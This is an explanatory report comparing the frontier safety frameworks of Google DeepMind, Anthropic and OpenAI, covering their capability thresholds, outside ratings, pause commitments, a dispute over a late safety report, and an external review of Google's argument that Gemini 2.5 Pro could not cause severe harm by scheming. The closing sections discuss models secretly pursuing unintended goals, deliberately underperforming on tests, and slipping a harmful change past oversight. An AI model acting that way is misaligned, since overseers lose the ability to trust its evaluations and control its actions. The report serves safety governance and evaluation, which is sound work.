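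Anthropic's CB-1 threshold depends on how much a model helps people and how much damage the weapon could do, while Google's CCL depends on expected harm, which also varies with how many people try to cause it. Because the thresholds measure different things, Opus 5.5 isn't necessarily more dangerous than Argon, even though Opus 5.5 has crossed CB-1 and Argon may only be near the CCL.

Suppose a model raises an amateur's chance of a successful attack from 0.1% to 1%, and each success would kill 10,000 people. With ten attempts a year, the model adds 900 expected deaths a year. With one attempt every ten years, it adds nine. The model helps each amateur equally in both cases, so the number of attempts does not affect whether it reaches CB-1, but might affect whether it reaches the CCL.

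The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. Google compares it with what an attacker could do without generative AI, and OpenAI with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic assumes that the team already has the best AI models of 2023. A model slightly better than those 2023 models could offer real uplift by Google's measure and very little by Anthropic's.

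All three companies consider the pace of progress in their thresholds for AI research, but only Anthropic and OpenAI give figures. Anthropic's threshold is double the previous pace, or two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. OpenAI's Critical level is reached when a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. Google requires a "substantial" speed-up. A model that tripled the pace could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, unless it also met OpenAI's alternative test of being a superhuman research scientist, and Google would have to decide whether the speed-up was substantial.

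A company can be unsure whether a model has crossed even a clearly defined threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, because it had promised one for any frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Google's framework has no general rule like this for doubtful cases.

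### One standard or several?

The clauses about rivals are a practical reason for a common standard. To use them, Google and OpenAI need to know how a rival's model compares with their own thresholds, but rivals do not publish results measured against those thresholds. Google would have to run its own tests on Astra or guess what a Critical rating implies for its own cyber CCL. If the thresholds were shared, each company could check the other's position, and a regulator could check both.

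A common standard would also help because one company's caution achieves little if others don't share it. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It wants countries to harmonize their rules, and suggests that auditors or standards bodies could begin with voluntary reviews.

OpenAI has made a similar appeal, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* from РБК-Україна. The company wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold, so that careful companies do not suffer commercially. It is considering measuring general capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. This would not replace thresholds for particular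 dangers, because two models could predict text about equally well even if only one developer had removed dangerous biology from the training data.

The best reason to keep separate frameworks is that nobody yet knows how to word the thresholds well. Anthropic revised its automated research threshold twice within five months of the February rewrite, and it admits that the idea has been hard to put into practice. A shared standard fixed in February would have kept wording that Anthropic soon found inadequate.

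Separate frameworks also cover more dangers. Only chemical and biological weapons and AI research have thresholds in all three, so a standard limited to common ground would leave out cyber attacks. Companies can still copy each other's good ideas, and OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. But they can also copy bad ones. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, praises Anthropic's honesty about what it could promise, but warns that other companies could use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

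A narrower agreement would bring much of the benefit without requiring the companies to adopt the same thresholds. They could measure a model's help against the same baseline, say how much harm they mean by "severe", and test their major models against each other's thresholds. OpenAI would then publish a result for Astra on Google's cyber CCL, and Google would say whether Argon reached OpenAI's Critical level.

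## What have outside reviewers found right and wrong with the framework?

Outside reviewers rank Google fairly high compared with other AI companies, but they rate the field as a whole poorly. They credit Google with covering a wide range of dangers and with linking its security recommendations to RAND's scale. They mainly object that the framework commits Google to too little and that outsiders can't check whether Google has followed it.

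### How Google scores

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest rating in its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven outside experts graded the nine companies covered. Google DeepMind got a C overall, scoring 2.01 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. The panel also gave it a C for its safety framework, based on version 3.1.

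The framework grade is more useful here than the overall grade, which also reflects watermarking, military work, and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could improve its overall grade without changing its framework.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, looked only at the frameworks. They scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Google scored 20% overall, with 22% for identifying risks, 21% for analyzing them, 27% for treating them and 12% for governance. They probably assessed version 3.0, because they credit Google with covering manipulation, which Google added in that version.

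| Rating | Edition judged | Google DeepMind's result | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | 2.0, then in force | C- overall (1.76) | Third of seven; Anthropic led with 2.64 |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Probably 3.0 | 20% | Fifth of 12; the median was 18% and Anthropic led with 34% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 3.1 | C overall (2.01), C for the framework | Third of nine; Anthropic led with 2.66 |

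The percentages are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, and a company that matched the best provision published by any of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54%. They checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could earn marks for having a threshold that is far too high.

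Scores under this method depend heavily on wording. Meta finished one point ahead of Google partly because Google relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary", although other ratings put Google ahead. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The two ratings are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the framework grades, though the institute's own panel did the grading. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 20% is no longer its latest rating of Google.

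### Too few promises

*On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, an essay on version 1.0, called the document "weak and unambitious". Another critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, shared this view and pointed out that the word "commit" did not appear in it. Google had described several grades of safeguards without saying which ones a model would need at each Critical Capability Level (CCL). It also planned to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, while Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase and OpenAI at every doubling.

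The essay still credited Google for publishing the framework, because people can criticize and improve even a weak plan once they can read it. It also praised the framework for applying to all of Google, whereas OpenAI's rules did not bind Microsoft, which had access to OpenAI's models.

Google had called version 1.0 exploratory and expected to implement it by early 2025, well before the risks became real. Later versions filled many of the gaps the essay listed, such as misalignment and manipulation. Google still has no process for finding kinds of risk it hasn't thought of, beyond a general commitment to keep looking. No company scored above 10% on this in SaferAI's study.

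Google now promises less on pausing. The essay understood version 1.0 to mean that Google would halt both development and deployment if a model reached a CCL before the safeguards were ready. Under version 3.1, Google only has to delay the release. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and the institute wants Google to restore them. The institute made similar criticisms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it.

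Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that cautious wording, which leaves companies discretion, may be pragmatic when nobody knows which safeguards will work. But they point out that a California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since a company can't easily violate a rule about what it "may" do. An official finding that it had broken its own safety rules might trouble Google more than the fine, which is small for a company of its size.

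### Thresholds that outsiders can't test

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review that a GovAI team member wrote in a personal capacity, praises version 3.1's new Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) because they make Google act on a risk before it becomes severe. It recommends that other companies consider something similar, but it criticizes how Google defined the TCLs. The review asks Google to explain how "significant" CBRN harm differs from "severe" harm. It also calls the stealth TCL "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it, even though this is arguably the most important TCL to get right.

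Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) encountered the same vagueness in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, when they tried to check Google's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Google had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

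Google DeepMind's researchers had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. That is reasonable, but Google should still say which definition it is using in the meantime. Lawmakers have started to define such harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic uses similar figures in the separate document it wrote to comply with such laws.

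Google could adopt a figure like this without claiming to know how likely an attack is. The figure would set how bad an outcome has to be to count, and Google would still have to judge whether a model makes that outcome likely enough to matter. Outsiders could then see whether they disagreed with the severity threshold or with Google's judgment of likelihood.

### Google as its own judge

Governance is Google's weakest area in SaferAI's study, and it would be one of the easiest to fix. If Google matched the best governance provisions its peers have already published, its governance score would rise from 12% to 75%. The four areas count equally, so its total score would rise from 20% to about 36%, higher than Anthropic's, without any change to its capability thresholds.

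Google added a governance section in version 3.1, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that it lacks detail. The section does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but it doesn't say when it would do so or what information they would get. The Future of Life Institute recommends an executive risk officer and an independent audit. It also says that Google pays some external testers, which limits their independence.

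Google's best answer so far is its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, published after both reviews. The report is 217 pages long, compared with 14 for the model card. Google said it expanded its reporting because capabilities were advancing quickly and the risks required more transparency and accountability.

The report resembles the regular risk reports that the GovAI team member had urged Google to copy from Anthropic. But it is still Google's own account, and some of its scores are hard to interpret without more context. Google hasn't committed to publishing such a report for every major model.

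### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

In late March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a safety report. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) allege that this broke three sets of promises: a 2023 pledge at the White House to publish reports on major new models, a code of conduct agreed by the G7 later that year, and commitments made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They do not allege a breach of the Frontier Safety Framework itself.

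Google told the reporters on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". It did not answer when they asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that by then Google was calling any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". Google described the model as a preview and said that a fuller report would come when the model became generally available.

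The dispute is about whether a preview counts as a release. Google's distinction between the two is weak, because members of the public could already use the model and Google was offering it widely to American college students. If the model could help someone do harm, calling it a preview would not prevent that.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and withheld the results. We can't tell which is true from the card's lateness. Because of the delay, people outside Google had only the company's word for three weeks that it had done the tests.

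Google later published a longer card. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute counted 17 pages in it, eight of them on severe risks, along with a separate 45-page paper on stealth and situational awareness. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini had about 31 pages, and Anthropic's for two Claude 4 models had 122. Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family. Bankston worried that this schedule might leave out fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original model.

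Google has been quicker to publish since then. Its model card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated the day of the model's release. The full safety report for Argon is dated October 2026, after Google had offered the model to trusted cyber defenders. This did not necessarily violate the framework, which exempts trusted testers, but outsiders again learned about the model before they could read the evidence on its safety.

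### When rivals are careless

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say that every leading developer's rules, including Google's, contain exceptions that depend on what rivals do, and they expect these exceptions to encourage a race to the bottom. Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies that measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together over time.

*On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* criticizes the framework and calls for strong security for models. But it concedes that there is no real point in one company reaching the third security level while others with similar models stay at zero, because a thief would steal one of the less protected models instead. This argument only works if the models are similar. If Google's model is well ahead, stealing a poorly guarded rival wouldn't give the thief an equivalent, so the argument no longer justifies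 matching the rival's weaker security.

The GovAI team member welcomed version 3.1's move to security level 2+ because AI companies increasingly see insiders as a serious threat. The change improves security as long as Google doesn't use its exceptions.

Calls for a pause are similarly conditional. Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one, but the Future of Life Institute notes that every such call from the leading companies depends on several of them, in several countries, stopping at once on terms that everyone can verify.

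### Misalignment without a CCL

Version 3.1 left misalignment without its own CCLs, and reviewers have mostly not objected. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* presumes that Google merged misalignment with AI research because the threats and safeguards are similar, and does not criticize the change.

A reasonable objection is that a model very good at hiding what it does but poor at research would reach only the stealth TCL, which doesn't require a safety case. The old misalignment CCLs were only illustrative, so the merger didn't remove a working requirement, though it did remove the most obvious place to put one.

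### A safety case under review

Google DeepMind has published a safety case in which it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If the argument and the test results are both right, the model can't do this harm, whatever its goals are.

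Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for flaws in Google's case. They praised its clear argument, its thoughtful tests, which Google had made public, and its unusually open discussion of possible weaknesses. The case also avoided the harder task of proving that the model had good intentions.

They found the first step poorly supported. Google had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill to do such damage. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

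Knight Capital's loss is a weak counterexample because it falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike is a better one because a single bad change got through even though nobody there was trying to evade oversight. A model with the right access might need only one change that looked like an honest mistake, which takes much less skill than a long campaign of deception.

For the second step, the reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the abilities in real use. Google had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. It also had not made clear whether the case covered the model alone or the model with tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant one laboratory or a company of about 185,000 people.

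Barrett and colleagues said these gaps reflected the state of the field and were not peculiar to Google. They couldn't tell whether Google had used the case to decide on a release or had written it purely as research. Some of the gaps matter less if it was research, but they would matter a great deal in a safety case for a model at a CCL, because Google's own governance function decides whether such a case is good enough.

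The argument may also not hold for long. It relies on the model lacking awareness of its situation, but that awareness makes a model more useful, so Google has a commercial reason to build it. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what behavior would make it invalid. Argon has since solved nearly all of Google's stealth and awareness challenges, so Google would struggle to make the same argument for it. Google would have to rely more on evidence about the model's tendencies, or on safeguards that work even if the model tries to get around them.

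Outside review of such a case before release looks feasible. Six people reviewed this one in their spare time, at about a day a week for three months. Working full time and dividing the work evenly, they could have finished in about three weeks, roughly half the time between Argon's debut and the general release of Gemini 4 Carbon.
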